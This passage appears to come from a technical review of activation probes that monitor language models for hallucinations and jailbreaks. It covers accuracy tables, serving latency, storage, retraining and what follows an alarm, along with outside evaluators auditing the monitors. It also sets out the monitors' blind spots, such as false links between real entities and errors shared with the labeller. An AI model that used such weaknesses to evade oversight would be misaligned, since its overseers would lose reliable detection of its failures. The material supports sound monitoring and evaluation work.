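A linear probe near the last layer then learned to predict the labels. A second version added LoRA adapters to the layers below the probe. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B on its own answers, first AUROC and then the share of hallucinated entities caught at a 10% false positive rate. HealthBench contains medical questions that the probes had not seen in training.

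| Detector | General factual questions (LongFact) | Medical questions (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 / 30% | 0.65 / 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 / 39% | 0.60 / 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 / 65% | 0.87 / 65% |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 / 72% | 0.91 / 71% |

These probes ran during live generation and kept their accuracy on a new subject, unlike many of the answer-level probes. Their training data also had to include long answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

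The false positive rate applies to each entity, so an answer with 30 correct names and dates would average three false alarms. The probe is also poorly suited to catching false connections between real things, such as crediting a real discovery to the wrong scientist, because no entity is invented. The paper describes the method as too unreliable for production.

Another drawback of the adapters is that, unlike a plain linear probe, they change the monitored model. Penalizing changes to the model's output probabilities can limit this. With a moderate penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's detector still had an AUROC of 0.89, and a language model judge chose the adapted model's answers over the original's 53% of the time.

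### Latency, storage and retraining

A probe needs little arithmetic, but connecting it to a live system can still slow the system down. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. Alfano and colleagues measured the effect on a whole serving system by running Beam on four GPUs with SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, and holding back each token until its score arrived. The table shows the results with 64 simultaneous users.

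| Set-up | Loss of output | Median wait for first token | Median time to full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | – | 288 ms | 3.16 s |
| Probe shares one of the four GPUs | 4.8% | 385 ms | 3.72 s |
| Probe has a fifth GPU | 0.6% | – | 3.50 s |

The 0.6% figure leaves out the cost of the extra hardware. Output per GPU falls by about a fifth when five GPUs do nearly the same work as four. A monitor that only marks suspicious text afterwards would not need to hold back tokens, so it could avoid much of the delay.

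Full monitoring systems use more compute than their probes alone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports OpenAI's estimate for its new safety monitoring as a whole, which does not isolate the overhead of probes.

Storage is mainly a problem during training. At runtime, ICP keeps 128 numbers per conversation, regardless of length. The attention-weighted probe for Gemini can likewise update two running sums per scorer instead of storing earlier tokens. But saving one layer's hidden states for ICP's 2.1 billion training tokens, at two bytes per number, would take about 22 terabytes. A detector that uses the complete layer trajectory would need that much for each layer. A well-equipped group can collect hidden states on this scale. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes gathering 3 billion activations overnight from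 Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open model.

Stored hidden states become outdated when the model changes, and Duan found that fine-tuning often degrades an old probe. An operator can still run the old labelled text through the new model and train a new probe on the resulting hidden states. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, a probe for Mistral-Small-24B trained on Llama-3.1-8B's labelled answers came within 0.02 AUROC of one trained on Mistral's own answers. ICP lost somewhat more, with its partial AUROC on Beam-generated conversations falling from 0.926 when trained on Beam's conversations to 0.897 when trained on DeepSeek V4.1's.

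An update therefore requires some new labels, though not a new million-label dataset, because a stronger model makes different mistakes and the operator needs recent healthy cases to reset the threshold. For an agent, the old runs may also contain actions that the new model would never take.

### What should follow an alarm

When a monitor detects misuse, the system can refuse the request, as intended. But a user whose question the model got wrong still wants an answer, so a system that monitors for failures needs a better response than blocking.

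The simplest way to act on a monitor's score is to stop the answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, a system stopped and gave an "I don't know" response whenever a token's score exceeded a threshold. Without the monitor, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of a set of difficult factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds raised accuracy on the questions it still answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, a loss few users would accept.

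Searching for evidence keeps more of the correct material. Suppose an answer contains 100 entities, 20 of them invented, and the probe catches 70% of the invented ones at a 10% false positive rate. It flags 14 invented and 8 correct entities. If the search-based check has the error rates measured for the labelling process and errs independently of the probe, it correctly rejects 11 of the 14 invented entities and wrongly rejects one of the 8 correct ones. The system would remove just over half of the invented entities with 22 searches instead of 100. None of the studies described here appears to have tested this combination, and the errors may not be independent, since the probe was trained on labels produced by the same kind of search.

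A retry makes sense when the failure is specific to that attempt. If the model lacks a fact it needs, a second answer is likely to be wrong too. Retrying after the run has finished is safe only if the agent has not already done something irreversible, such as sending an email or deleting a file. An alarm just before such an action could justify a pause even if many alarms are false.

Human review suits cases in which an error would do serious harm and alarms are few. OpenAI places several automated steps between its probes and its staff: a model reviews the activity, an agent investigates it, and a further automated investigation follows. A hallucination monitor for a medical or legal service could similarly run a search before passing a case to a human reviewer. In ordinary chat, marking the doubtful words for the reader may be more useful than these forms of review, because a false mark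 does little harm.

### Who can run and check a monitor

Companies that serve their own models and anyone who hosts an open-weight model have the access needed to monitor activations. Alfano and colleagues provide instructions for adding ICP to SGLang and vLLM, two common serving programs. The probe works only with Beam and one cyber policy, so a host of another model would have to train a new probe. Customers of a closed model can run an open observer model on the finished text, or rely on the provider to run a monitor and share its scores.

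Relying on the provider creates a need for outside checks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of employees. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company within agreed limits. Such evaluators could check a failure monitor if they can see its scores and a sample of real traffic.

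Evaluators would not necessarily need the hidden states. The provider could fix the threshold and record the alarms, while the evaluators label a random sample of runs, including runs without an alarm, without seeing the scores. Independent labels matter because a monitor can reproduce its labeller's errors. Alfano and colleagues inspected chunks that ICP had flagged in harmful conversations but the labelling model had called harmless, and many appeared to contain harmful content. Comparing the probe with the labeller would not reveal errors they share, so someone has to check the facts or the task results directly to find them.
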